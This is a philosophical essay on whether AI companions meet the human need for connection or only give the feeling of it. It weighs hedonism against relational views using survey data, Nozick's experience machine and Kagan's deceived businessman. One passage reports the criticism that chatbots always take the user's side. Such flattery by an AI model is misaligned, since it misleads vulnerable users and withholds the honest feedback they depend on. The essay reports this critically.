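# AI companionship: does feeling connected meet the need for connection?

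## What AI companions offer and what it means to need company

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for company, friendship, romance or emotional support. Some firms build products for this, but a general chatbot such as ChatGPT also counts when someone uses it this way. Many users report that they feel heard and accepted in these conversations, and less lonely because of them. It is harder to tell whether the conversations meet people's need for company, partly because that need is hard to define.

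Denise, to take an ordinary case, is fifty-four, works from home and lives alone in a town she moved to for a job. Most evenings she spends an hour typing to a chatbot about her day. Its replies are kind and refer to things she wrote the night before, and she usually goes to bed feeling understood. After a year she feels better, but she sees as little of other people as before. Does she now have the connection she was missing, or only the feeling that normally comes with it?

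Denise knows she is typing to a program, she hasn't dropped any friends for it, and her relief is real, so her case doesn't raise the usual worries about delusion and neglect. It is still unclear what she needed before she opened the app.

### Who uses AI companions

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) describes dedicated AI companion products as applications that run on large language models, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT. The user can design a persona, the application keeps a memory of earlier conversations, and the exchanges can become emotionally or sexually intimate. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples.

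Most people who look for company from AI seem to use general-purpose systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults before a month-long trial of more and less sociable chatbots. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% used a product designed for companionship. Use was more common among young people, and far more common among people who already used AI heavily for other things.

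The 33% includes people who once asked ChatGPT how to get through a breakup as well as people who talk to Replika every night. Denise belongs with the 4%, which would still be around two million adults if the sample is representative of the country. Kirk and colleagues also cite reports that put companionship use among American teenagers as high as 70%, and a count of hundreds of millions of users across Replika, Character.AI, Snapchat's My AI and similar services. These figures presumably include many people who tried a service only once. Kirk and colleagues class the bonds that do form as parasocial, the term psychologists use for one-sided attachments such as a viewer's to a television presenter.

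*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) looks more closely at committed users, drawing on a survey of 467 adults in the US and UK who talk to text-based AI for social purposes. Of these, 74.9% named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion, and they spent about 5.5 hours a week with it on average, though the hours varied widely. Sahandi and Banks sorted them into five groups, from people who treated the system as a useful object to people who felt an intimate bond with it. Satisfaction of what psychologists call the need for relatedness rose steadily from the first group to the last, while loneliness was only weakly related to group.

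These users may be in Denise's situation, with one need met and another problem remaining, but a survey taken once can't show what the chatbot changed. The loneliest people may form the deepest bonds, get some relief, and end up as lonely as everyone else. The relatedness measure also covers only how far a relationship gives a *sense* of care, closeness and belonging, so treating a high score as a satisfied need assumes that the need is for that sense.

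### Loneliness, isolation, companionship and belonging

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Letitia Anne Peplau and Daniel Perlman defined loneliness as the distress people feel when their relationships are fewer or of lower quality than they want. Social isolation is having few relationships or little contact with people, however one feels about it. An outsider could estimate someone's isolation fairly well from their diary and phone bill, but would have to ask them whether they feel lonely.

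Isolation and loneliness can each occur without the other. A retired shepherd who sees the postman most mornings and his sister at Christmas is isolated, but he likes it that way and isn't lonely. A first-year student who eats with her five flatmates nearly every night, but wouldn't tell any of them that she is thinking of dropping out, is lonely without being isolated.

Peplau and Perlman define loneliness as a gap between the relationships a person wants and the ones she has, so it can shrink if she has more or wants less. Denise's loneliness might fall because she now counts the chatbot as a relationship, because her evenings with it have left her wanting less from people, or because she has made a friend. A questionnaire that measures only how lonely she feels would record the same improvement in each case.

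Companionship also differs from belonging. Companionship is having someone to share time, talk and activity with, while belonging is being an accepted and lasting part of a relationship or group. A man working abroad who phones his family twice a year may fully belong to it but have no companionship from it. Scholars disagree about whether a program can be the "someone" in companionship. Banks and Li report that some think a companion must have a mind, because it has to choose the relationship and keep choosing it. Banks and Li's own working definition of companionship with a machine is looser, requiring a coordinated connection that the person values for its own sake, that unfolds over time, and that feels good.

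### The need to belong

The standard psychological account of this need is Baumeister and Leary's *The Need to Belong* (1995), which argues that people have a basic drive to form and keep at least a few lasting, positive relationships. They used "need" to mean that someone who lacks such relationships should become ill or suffer other lasting harm, not just temporary disappointment. They said the hypothesis would be refuted if, for example, many people lived happy, healthy lives in social isolation.

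According to Baumeister and Leary, a person needs frequent contact that is pleasant, or at least mostly free of conflict, within a bond that she perceives as stable, caring and likely to continue. Chatting every day with indifferent strangers doesn't fully meet this need, and neither does being in a devoted couple who never see each other. In 1973 the sociologist Robert Weiss had separated social loneliness, which comes from too little contact, from emotional loneliness, which comes from having no intimate tie. Baumeister and Leary instead thought that a single need for regular contact with people to whom one feels connected lay behind both.

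Denise clearly has the frequent contact. Whether she has the bond depends on how one reads the article. On its first page, Baumeister and Leary describe the bond as a fact about two people, a lasting framework of concern for each other's welfare. A few pages later, they describe it in terms of what one person perceives. People must *believe* that the other cares about them, and "the perception of the bond is essential for satisfying the need to belong". They even suggest that mutual concern may be desirable rather than essential, and that seeing oneself as the recipient of another's lasting concern may be decisive.

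"Essential" means necessary. Nearly everyone would accept that parents' love doesn't give a child a sense of belonging if the child never notices it. It doesn't follow that perceiving concern is enough when there is none. The difference seldom mattered in 1995, since a person who had felt cared for by the same people for years was usually right about them, but it matters a good deal with a chatbot. Felt connection is the experience of being close to, understood by or accepted by another, and Denise has that. Actual connection would be a relationship with someone who knows her, cares about her and acts on that care, which she lacks on most accounts of what chatbots are.

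Baumeister and Leary allow for substitutes, since a new friend can in time replace an old one, but the substitutes they had in mind were human. They also offer an evolutionary explanation, in which groups shared food, looked after children and fought off enemies, so people who felt distress when alone and pleasure in company did better than people who felt neither. On this account, the feelings were useful because they led people to groups that actually fed and defended them. But an explanation of where the feelings came from can't by itself establish what a person lacks today if she has the feelings without the group.

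Their evidence does make Denise's attachment unsurprising, because people form bonds with little reason to. In the Robbers Cave experiment, boys assigned at random to new groups quickly became loyal to them, and several studies found that people grew attached to whoever happened to live nearby. Baumeister and Leary took this readiness as a sign of how strong the drive is. It is much weaker evidence about whether any particular attachment satisfies the drive.

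Gabriel and Schneider (2024), in *The Need for Social Embeddedness*, credit the article with more than 30,000 citations but object that its account leaves out forms of belonging beyond one-to-one bonds. If they are right, a person with a good confidant, whether human or chatbot, could still have an unmet need to belong because she isn't part of anything larger.

### Needing and wanting

If company is a need in the serious sense, Denise's own view of her evenings can't settle whether they meet it. In this sense, a person needs a thing if, the world being as it is, she can avoid harm only by having it. The philosopher David Wiggins distinguished this from needing something for a particular purpose in his essay "Claims of Need". McLeod (2014), in *Absolute Biological Needs*, retells his example of a man who says he needs £200 to buy a suit. The man does need the money for the suit, but a listener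 can reply that he doesn't need the money, because he doesn't need the suit. Repeating what the money is for doesn't answer this. He has to show that he can't get on without the suit, that his life will be blighted or something of the kind.

What a person wants, by contrast, depends on how she thinks of it. A patient may want the tablets in the branded box and refuse the ones in the plain box, not knowing that the drug is the same. If she needs the drug, she needs it under either label, even if she has never heard of it. Philosophers therefore say that "want" is an intentional verb and "need" is not. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, finds Wiggins convincing on this and adds that all organisms have needs, including trees, which have no thoughts. So a person's need for water is not met by her believing that she drank.

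McLeod goes further and denies that anyone can feel a need. People feel thirst, but a medicine can make someone thirsty who doesn't need a drink. People can also have a need without knowing it. They discover their needs roughly as doctors discover diseases, by inferring them from signs and symptoms. If the same is true of company, loneliness looks like a symptom of needing it. It is usually a good sign when loneliness goes away, but the need may remain, just as a painkiller can relieve pain without treating its cause.

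McLeod shows at most that needing is not itself a feeling. What someone needs can still be a feeling, so Denise may need only to feel connected. Someone in severe pain, for example, needs relief whatever anyone believes, and that relief is a change in how she feels. We can't tell from the grammar of "need" whether the need for company is more like the need for water or the need for pain relief.

Philosophers who list basic needs tend to include company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, David Braybrooke counts companionship among the things people must have to manage as citizens, parents, householders and workers, and Len Doyal and Ian Gough include "significant primary relationships". Such lists leave open what satisfies each need. One person meets the need for recreation by listening to music, while another can meet it only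 by walking in the mountains. Perhaps a chatbot is likewise one of several things that can meet the need for companionship. Or perhaps the need is what Wiggins calls "scarcely substitutable", and almost nothing can replace human company.

How strictly need should be tied to harm is also unsettled. In *To Have a Need*, Colton accepts the link as roughly right but finds Wiggins's detailed analysis inadequate, and argues that people also need what reduces danger. The contented shepherd seems to avoid harm without much company, so on the strict reading he doesn't need more. But if regular visitors would make him less likely to lie undiscovered after a fall, then on Colton's broader reading he may need them even if he has never missed having them.

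Anyone who says that Denise needs company therefore has to say what harm she faces without it, and what would prevent that harm. There are four main answers. On the experience view, she has what she needs as long as she feels connected, reliably and over time. On the relation view, only actual connection meets the need, however she feels. On the function view, anything that prevents the harms caused by a lack of company meets the need, whether that is a friend, a dog or a program. On the partial view, companionship and belonging have several parts, and an AI companion can supply some of them.

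## The view that the need is met when a person feels connected

Denise's evenings were lonely before she installed the chatbot, and now they mostly aren't. On the experience view, that could be enough to meet her need for connection, whether or not anyone is on the other end of the conversation. This conclusion follows from a serious theory of what makes a life go well. Many people find it too simple, but anyone who rejects it has to say what else Denise is missing.

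### Experience as the only thing that matters

The theory is hedonism about wellbeing, which holds that how well a life goes for the person living it depends only on its pleasures and pains. "Pleasure" here covers anything that feels good, including feeling understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces hedonism's appeal to the thought that nothing could benefit me unless I enjoyed it.

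Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, gives a precise version of this view, on which, if two beings feel exactly the same pleasures and pains over their lives, neither is better off in any respect. Suppose a second Denise gets her evening messages from a devoted old friend, and every moment of the two women's lives feels the same. On this definition, the friend's devotion makes the second woman's life no better for her.

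Bramble bases this on what philosophers call the experience requirement, the claim that something can benefit or harm a person only if it changes what her experiences are like. He argues that if success or friendship could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, it could presumably do so after she died. But Van Gogh's enormous posthumous fame doesn't seem to have made his life any less unfortunate. Bramble concludes that nothing benefits us after death, and that the best explanation is that death ends our experiences. On this view, a friend's concern that never affected anything Denise felt would do her no good.

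One could reply that friendship, unlike fame, requires a person to take part. The dead can't, which would explain, without appealing to experience, why friendship benefits only the living. Bramble asks why being alive should matter if the benefit doesn't have to be felt. People who think friendship is good in itself will probably answer that the benefit lies in taking part.

A natural compromise is that Denise needs both the feeling of connection and a real friend who gives her that feeling. Bramble shows that this gives up the experience requirement. Suppose she had such a friend, who then secretly stopped caring about her but kept up a perfect act. By the compromise, she would have lost something she needed, although nothing she felt had changed.

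The hedonist can extend this account of wellbeing to needs just by adding the link between need and harm. If all harm lies in how a life feels, people need company because of how life feels without it, and anything that supplies the missing feelings meets the need. People can still need what they don't want. Bramble imagines a retired colonel who thinks love is weak and worthless and is annoyed to find himself growing close to his long-lost daughter, even though the feeling may be the best thing that ever happens to him.

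Defenders of the experience view also have to explain why feeling connected is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that pleasure is what is good for us from the further claim that pleasure is good because it is pleasant. Someone who accepts only the first claim could value feeling connected because it fulfils our social nature. They would then have to ask whether the feeling fulfils that nature when nobody else is involved, a question the experience view is supposed to make unnecessary.

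Few philosophers now defend hedonism. A main reason is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user any experience they want. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes later experiments that cast doubt on how compelling the example is.

Even a hedonist may doubt that a chatbot gives Denise everything a friend would. Bramble thinks that in practice the pleasures of love require love, because people who don't love us eventually get things slightly wrong around us. They are too impatient or too patient, or they miss the moment when we wanted cheering up. In *The Truman Show*, for example, a man raised among skilled actors is miserable without knowing why, and is drawn to the one woman who actually likes him.

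This is a claim about causes, and new technology could prove it wrong. Bramble accepts that if a machine could work out the right behaviour, a life with it might be best for a person. He was writing in 2016, years before anyone could have a conversation like Denise's. Still, "too patient" fairly describes a common complaint about chatbots. In the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry says that chatbots always take the user's side, whereas a friend will sometimes tell you to get out of bed or to apologise.

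Denise might not notice that anything was missing. Bramble borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, in which a refrigerator whines for so long that its owner stops hearing it, and he realizes how unpleasant the noise was only when it stops. If we can fail to notice our own experiences in this way, Denise's sincere report that she feels connected is good evidence about her evenings, but she could still be wrong.

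### Ending the feeling of loneliness

A simpler argument for the experience view doesn't need a theory of wellbeing. Peplau and Perlman define loneliness as a kind of distress, so if the distress has gone, the loneliness has gone. A doctor can tell a patient who feels fine that he has high blood pressure, but it would be odd to tell Denise that she is lonely but doesn't feel it. So if loneliness was her problem and the chatbot ended it, the chatbot solved her problem.

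*AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*, a press release from Durham University Business School, summarises one qualitative and four quantitative studies by Varqa Shamsi Bahar and colleagues (2026), with 1,447 participants in the UK and US. The researchers asked people how they used AI companions and what the conversations were like. People were less lonely when they perceived the companion as attentive, non-judgmental and responsive, a combination the researchers call "synthetic mindfulness". They propose that this perception reduces loneliness by making users feel accepted, valued and connected, and by making them feel worthy of attention, which raises their self-esteem.

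According to Infobae's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial podría ayudar a aliviar la soledad* (2026), a news report, the last of the quantitative studies tested these routes with structural equation models. These models estimate how far one set of answers accounts for the link between two others. Once the model included felt belonging and self-esteem, synthetic mindfulness had no significant direct link to loneliness. This pattern, called full mediation, is what one would expect if the chatbot reduced loneliness only by making people feel that they belonged and mattered.

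But other explanations would produce the same pattern. A person with good friends may feel accepted in general, and so be less lonely, think better of herself and judge her chatbot more kindly. Feeling unaccepted is also a large part of feeling lonely, so a questionnaire about one will partly measure the other. An experiment that varied how attentive the chatbot was could help separate these explanations. The press release doesn't say which of the studies, if any, were experiments, and describes the two feelings as "associated with" lower loneliness. The evidence that chatbots can relieve loneliness is firmer. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that AI companions reduced momentary loneliness over a day and a week.

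If Bahar and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the experience view gains considerable support. Users would feel that they belong and matter, and those feelings would have the effect that friends' acceptance normally has. But the study measured a *sense* of belonging, and Denise's answers to a questionnaire can't establish whether she actually belongs anywhere.

Someone who holds the experience view also has to decide which feeling matters. In the survey by Sahandi and Banks, the kind of relationship people had with their AI accounted for 34% of the variation in how cared for and close they felt, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. A user can feel close to her chatbot and still feel that she has nobody to do anything with. If loneliness is the feeling that matters, a warm relationship with a chatbot is weaker evidence of a met need than it looks.

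### Knowing a friend's mind only from outside

Perry says in the Harvard Gazette that people want someone who "actually shares our pain or shares our joy", and that a chatbot only mimics this. But Denise can't directly observe whether her friends share her feelings either. She has always had to judge from what they say, how they look when they say it, and whether they turn up.

The philosopher John Danaher has developed this point the most. In a 2017 essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he set out the usual case against robot friends, which is that the best kind of friendship, in Aristotle's sense, requires shared interests, values and concerns, and a robot with no inner life can't share any. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he argues that robots could plausibly be such friends. *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, from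 the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, summarizes his argument that we credit human friends with these qualities because they perform consistently in certain ways, so it would be arbitrary to refuse that credit to a robot that performed the same way.

Danaher is right that behaviour is our evidence that someone cares, but the evidence is different from the caring itself. Most people know how much money they have only from what their bank tells them, but a forged statement won't pay the rent. Behaviour is also weaker evidence in a chatbot's case. A friend's kind words usually come from concern, whereas a language model trained on human writing can produce them with or without it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI similarly objects that a related argument assumes AI can be caring, when the dispute is about whether AI has the inner features that caring requires.

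Many users don't seem to draw Danaher's inference anyway. Sahandi and Banks asked people how far they thought their AI could have experiences such as joy or fear. Even the most attached group averaged 3.94 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly the midpoint. They felt very close to their AI without being convinced that it could feel anything. Their closeness apparently doesn't depend on a false belief, which helps defend the experience view against the charge that it recommends a delusion. The result also suggests that people can feel cared for without believing that they are.

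Even without Danaher's conclusion that the robot is a friend, a hedonist can say that a friend's concern benefits Denise only through what she experiences, so a program that gives her the same experiences gives her the same benefit. The bank statement doesn't refute this, because a person with a forged one will eventually find that she can't pay the rent, and she will feel that. Friends obviously reach us through experience, but the hedonist has to show that the experience is the only benefit they give us, and our ignorance of other minds doesn't show that.

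### Perception and the significance of a relationship

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue that conversations with an AI matter mainly because the user feels she is in a relationship, and that whether the AI feels the same is "largely irrelevant". This seems at first to support the experience view.

They base this on psychological research into unreciprocated friendships and attachments to media figures, which affect people's behaviour and wellbeing even though only one side perceives the relationship. They also say that for an exchange to seem like a relationship, a person has to perceive that each side's behaviour affects the other, that the other can't simply be replaced, and that past conversations carry over into later ones, as they already do when a chatbot remembers Denise's week.

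All of this concerns effects. To predict whether Denise will sleep better, take the chatbot's advice or cancel dinner with her sister, we should find out what she perceives. But this doesn't show that nothing else matters to her. A man who wrongly believes his brother has forgiven him will also sleep better, but he may still have wanted his brother to actually forgive him. To get from the claim about effects to a claim about value, we have to return to the hedonist view that only the effects on a person's feelings count.

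Kirk and colleagues say that AI companions may satisfy the need for relatedness "in some ways", but they don't claim that perceiving a relationship is enough. They also ask how to balance this against the need for authentic human connection, and there would be little to balance if perceiving a relationship were enough.

### Feeling connected tonight and over a lifetime

Bramble thinks only how well a person's life goes as a whole matters in itself, not how well off she is at a moment, so hedonism on this view doesn't require people to maximise how they feel tonight. On his account, an event harms a person if it makes her life as a whole worse in some respect than it would otherwise have been. To judge whether the chatbot harms Denise, we therefore have to compare her life with it to the life she would have had without it, even if she feels better than she did last year.

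Suppose we could score how connected she feels each year from 0 to 10 and add up the scores, using invented numbers. With the chatbot, she scores 5 every year for ten years. Without it, she scores 3 in a miserable first year, joins a choir because she can't stand the evenings, and scores 6 every year after that. Her total with the chatbot is higher after two years (10 to 9), equal after three (15 each), and lower after ten (50 to 57).

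Throughout this example, Denise feels better with the chatbot than she did at the start, and she would say so in every survey. A one-year study would correctly find a clear benefit for that year. The harm comes entirely from her not joining the choir. If she would never have joined anything and would have stayed at 3 for the whole decade, the chatbot is plainly good for her, because her total over the decade is 50 with it and 30 without it.

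On the experience view, a companion that relieved her loneliness tonight but made her lonelier next year would do worse still, whether or not it cared about her. De Freitas himself calls the relief "temporary" in the Harvard Gazette. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that among Character.AI users with few offline ties, heavier use was correlated with lower wellbeing, though this doesn't show that the use caused it.

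People who hold this view can also object to an AI companion that is unreliable. Kirk and colleagues cite users who were heartbroken when a company changed its rules on sexual content, and others who grieved when a service closed. Human friends also move away and die, but a single business decision can end thousands of attachments to AI companions at once.

Kirk and colleagues describe the tension between present and future selves as a conflict between pleasure and meaning, but someone who cares only about pleasure faces it too, because they still have to weigh tonight's pleasure against next year's. This helps explain the advice from Bahar and colleagues that AI companions should play a temporary role and complement human relationships. Even if feeling that one belongs is what counts, it could make sense for the source of that feeling to be temporary if people who rely on it for years end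 up feeling that they belong less.

The sum above follows Jeremy Bentham, who thought the value of a pleasure depended on how intense it was and how long it lasted. Bramble thinks a pleasure that merely repeats an earlier one adds nothing in itself to a life, although it may keep a person going. On his view, friendships keep adding to a life because they change as the people in them do, while Denise's nightly comfort adds little or nothing if it feels much the same in March as it did in October. But his view also implies that a second year of loneliness that felt exactly like the first would make her life no worse in itself. That is hard to believe, so Bentham's sum seems closer to the truth about loneliness.

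### Relief from loneliness and the need behind it

The argument that ending the feeling of loneliness solves the problem looks incomplete. An appetite suppressant ends hunger, but the person who takes it still needs to eat. If loneliness is also a signal that someone lacks something, ending the feeling could leave her worse off, because she stops looking for what she lacks. In the invented example, Denise went to the choir because she was lonely.

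The hedonist can reasonably reply that going without food is bad because of what follows, such as weakness, pain and an early death that cuts off all later pleasure. She can therefore agree that the suppressant is dangerous without accepting that anything matters apart from experience. She also counts any later suffering that Denise's lack of friends causes, such as lying on the kitchen floor for two days after a fall, or a worse old age. She then asks the critic to name something Denise lacks that will *never* affect how her life feels, and to explain why Denise needs it.

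This reply saves hedonism, but the hedonist has to accept that Denise can stop feeling lonely and still need people. The simple argument, that her need has gone because her loneliness has, therefore fails. The remaining dispute is about a case that may be rare. Suppose Denise dies at ninety, having felt connected every evening and never needed anyone to come round, and friends would not have made her any happier. The hedonist says that she had all the company she needed. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why it mattered that nobody cared about her, when it never affected how she felt.

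## The view that the need is for someone who cares back

On the relation view, the Denise who died at ninety went without something she needed because nobody cared about her, however pleasant her evenings were. People need to matter to someone, and whether they do depends on the other person as well as on them. If an old friend worries when Denise doesn't answer the phone, then Denise matters to her. A chatbot could give Denise every feeling that comes with friendship without giving her anyone who worries about her.

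On the relation view, meeting the need takes both a feeling of connection and someone who really cares back. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, describe friendship as care for each other's own sake, which both friends recognise and welcome, together with some shared life. A schoolfriend who thinks fondly of Denise every day but never writes isn't much of a friend to her.

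Philosophers who defend that second requirement usually appeal to one of two imagined cases.

### The experience machine and the deceived businessman

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine, in which neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose your experiences from a large library, and once inside you don't know you are in the tank. Other people can plug in too, so nobody outside needs you. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

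In the 1974 version, users come out every two years to choose again. Nozick's 1989 version is for life, which gives a cleaner choice between two lives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends reading the argument as an inference to the best explanation, roughly as follows:

1. If only how a life feels matters to how well it goes, each of us would do best to plug in, since life in the machine feels better.
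2. Most people judge that they shouldn't plug in, even when they consider only their own good.
3. The best explanation is that something besides how life feels, such as contact with reality, is good for us.
4. So it is probably false that only how a life feels matters.

A blunter version goes straight from what most people value to what is valuable. That doesn't follow, because most people could be wrong.

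Shelly Kagan's case has no machine in it. As Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, retells it, two businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, thriving firms and the respect of their community. One of them was right. The other man's wife was having an affair, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the firm was about to go bankrupt. He never found out. The argument is shorter than Nozick's:

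1. The two men's lives felt exactly the same to them.
2. If only how a life feels matters to how well it goes, their lives went equally well.
3. The life of the man whose family loved him went better.
4. So something besides how a life feels matters.

Kagan's case is more relevant to companionship than Nozick's machine. Someone who refuses the machine may want to write a real novel or climb a real mountain, and may not be thinking about friends. Kagan's deceived businessman already lives in the real world with a real family, and most of what he lacks has to do with how other people regard him.

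Even so, he is unloved, deceived and robbed, and we could be reacting to any of these. Weijers raises a further objection, which he calls the freebie problem. Suppose I am 95% sure that only experience matters. The two lives feel the same, so I lose nothing by preferring the one with real love in it, and there is a 5% chance that I gain something. My preference is sensible even if I'm nearly a hedonist, so it is weak evidence of how much love matters when nobody feels its absence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey of this kind by Rowland, in which over 90% of people preferred a stranger's life in touch with reality to an equally happy one without it. But Rowland didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good.

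A better test would make people give up some happiness to get the love. Nozick's experience machine is such a test, since anyone who refuses it gives up a great deal of pleasure. Denise's choice may be another, since her chatbot is always available and never in a bad mood, while human friends cancel, sulk and need favours.

Even if both arguments succeed, they show only that love makes a life better. Writing a great novel may also make a life better, but nobody *needs* to write one. To show that love is a need, defenders of the relation view must also claim that living without anyone's care is a serious harm. One reason to think so is that if the businessman learned the truth on his last day, he would probably feel that his life had been going badly for decades, not just since he found out. Weijers replies that the betrayals we know about are the ones that came out, usually with awful results,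 so our intuitions about a betrayal that never comes out may be unreliable.

One explanation of why the absence of love would harm the businessman is that he wanted love and didn't get it. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit describes a "Success Theory", on which a life goes better when the person's desires about her own life come true, whether or not she finds out. A man who strongly wants not to be deceived is then worse off if he is deceived. But if Denise has stopped wanting anyone to care about her, the theory implies that she loses nothing when no one does, whereas a need isn't supposed to depend on what she wants.

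The relation view is therefore stronger if it claims that being cared for is good for people in itself. Sparrow (2015) takes this approach in *Robots in aged care*, arguing from objective elements of welfare instead of from happiness. A hedonist will object that this doesn't explain why being cared for is good. But she can't explain why pleasure is good either, except by saying that it obviously is, and most people find it about as obvious that love is good.

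### Company without deception

Denise's situation differs from that of someone plugged into Nozick's machine. She isn't in a tank, and nobody has lied to her. She knows she is typing to software, and she does it for an hour and then goes to bed. She also has no loving family to lose by talking to it. In a column in The New World, the writer overlooks these differences when comparing chatbot friends to the machine and advising readers not to plug in.

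In *Re-examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions*, Vlad redesigns the machine to resemble AI companions. Its users plug in for an hour or two, remember their real lives throughout, and can leave whenever they like. She expects many more people to accept this machine than Nozick's, and fears that they would gradually prefer it to everything else. This long-term effect would be a good reason for caution, but it leaves open whether a user who sticks to an hour a day is missing anything during that hour.

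A closer match may be Hindriks and Douven's version, which replaced the machine with a pill that would give people pleasant feelings without changing their perception of the world. The share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The article points out that someone deciding about the pill is choosing between pleasure and having feelings that suit her situation, not between pleasure and reality. Denise's case is similar. She has no false beliefs about her evenings, but she feels cared for when, as far as anyone can tell, nothing is caring for her.

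Suppose we remove the deception from Kagan's example. The businessman's wife has told him that she doesn't love him, and he has got over it. They have dinner together, she is amusing company, and he enjoys himself as much as the man whose wife adores him. I think most people would still say that he is missing something, and that it is the same thing he was missing before he knew, because his wife's honesty ended the deception without making her love him.

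Weijers offers a case that separates the two in the other direction, although he designed it to help the hedonist. Jenny is a committed atheist who loves arguing against religion with her husband, Fred. Fred secretly becomes a believer and hides it from her for the rest of their lives. His new faith makes him a more attentive husband, so she is happier than she would have been if she had known the truth. Weijers asks whether her life is better than that of a Jenny whose husband never changed or deceived her and whose marriage had the usual ups and downs. He gives no survey results in the slides. Anyone who thinks the deceived Jenny did better has to accept that a large, lifelong deception needn't spoil a life. Jenny seems much luckier than the businessman, which the relation view can explain by Fred's love for her and the hedonist can explain by her greater happiness. Her case therefore doesn't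 show which view is right, but it does suggest that deception isn't the main thing wrong with the businessman's life.

An argument remains, but it is weaker. We pity the businessman largely because we imagine him as a dupe, and we don't feel the same kind of pity for the cheerful man who knows the truth. If he says he has all he wants from his marriage, we may wonder whether he *needs* more or whether we would just want more in his place.

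Denise's lack of a family also changes the comparison. Kagan compares a man without love to a man with it. If nobody would have loved Denise anyway, she lacks actual connection with or without the chatbot, so the chatbot didn't cause the lack. A widow who talks to her husband's photograph every evening may get real comfort from it, and nobody would tell her to stop just because he can't hear her, but we wouldn't say that she still has his company. Someone who holds the relation view can likewise accept that the chatbot comforts Denise, and see no reason for her to stop using it, without saying that it gives her actual connection.

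Grace Helton defends a harsher conclusion in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* (2026), where she argues that some relationships with chatbots imitate friendship in a way that obstructs the exercise of our capacity for it. In the sequel, *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, she counts this as bad in itself, whatever its consequences. But it is hard to see what Denise's chatbot obstructs on an evening when she would otherwise have watched television. If it keeps her from making friends, that matters a great deal, but as a consequence of the relationship rather than as something bad in itself.

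### Attachment to the status quo

A different objection is that people may refuse to plug into Nozick's machine because they dislike giving up the life they have, whatever that life is like. Psychologists call this status quo bias. The philosopher Felipe de Brigard (2010) tested the idea in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by reversing the case. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been the product of a computer program, and to say whether they would stay connected or leave for reality. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, most of the students should choose to leave.

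Whether students chose to leave depended on what they were told about life outside. De Brigard told some that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and a third group nothing about life outside. He later added to the third version that life outside was "not at all like" the life they knew. The table shows de Brigard's results, as reported by Vlad, alongside those from Weijers's tests of other versions.

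| What people had to decide | Tested by | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to enter Nozick's 1974 machine | Weijers | about 16% |
| Whether to stay, with prison outside | de Brigard | 87% |
| Whether to stay, with a rich artist's life outside | de Brigard | 50% |
| Whether to stay, told nothing about life outside | de Brigard | 46% |
| Whether to stay, with a very different life outside | de Brigard | 59% |
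| Whether a stranger who already spends half his time in the machine should enter for good | Weijers | 55% |

The prison result shows very little, though it is the most striking. Someone can value reality highly and still not want to spend her life in jail to have it, and Nozick had asked readers to set aside comparisons with a life of suffering. The version that doesn't describe the real life is a bigger problem for his view, because only about half of the students would leave a simulated life, whereas most people in Weijers's test refused to enter one.

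De Brigard's groups were small, however, with 24 students in each of the three main conditions. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, adds that de Brigard never gave his students Nozick's original question, so comparing answers to the two questions means comparing different groups of people. Weijers gave first-year students several versions of the question. His final version asks about a stranger who has already spent half his life in the machine, so that either choice would change the stranger's situation.

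Support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and this one. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks the rise into three steps: 16 points from removing irrelevant details, 12 from asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 from splitting the stranger's time. Only the last step deals with the status quo alone, though choosing for a stranger probably weakens the bias too. So attachment to the status quo seems real, but it explains only part of why people refuse. Weijers also found that 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine failed to accept the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Löhr in which such failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

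Basil Smith, whose reply is the most interesting for the relation view, noticed that leaving de Brigard's machine means losing everyone you know. When Smith tested a similar version that stressed having to start life again, 71% chose to stay. The apparent general dislike of change may partly be attachment to particular people. Weijers accepts that this inflates de Brigard's results but thinks some status quo bias remains.

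This reply supports the relation view less than it seems to. De Brigard's students have just been told that the people they would miss are simulations. If they would still stay for the sake of those friends, they value the friendships without believing that the friends care about them. But valuing something doesn't show that it meets a need.

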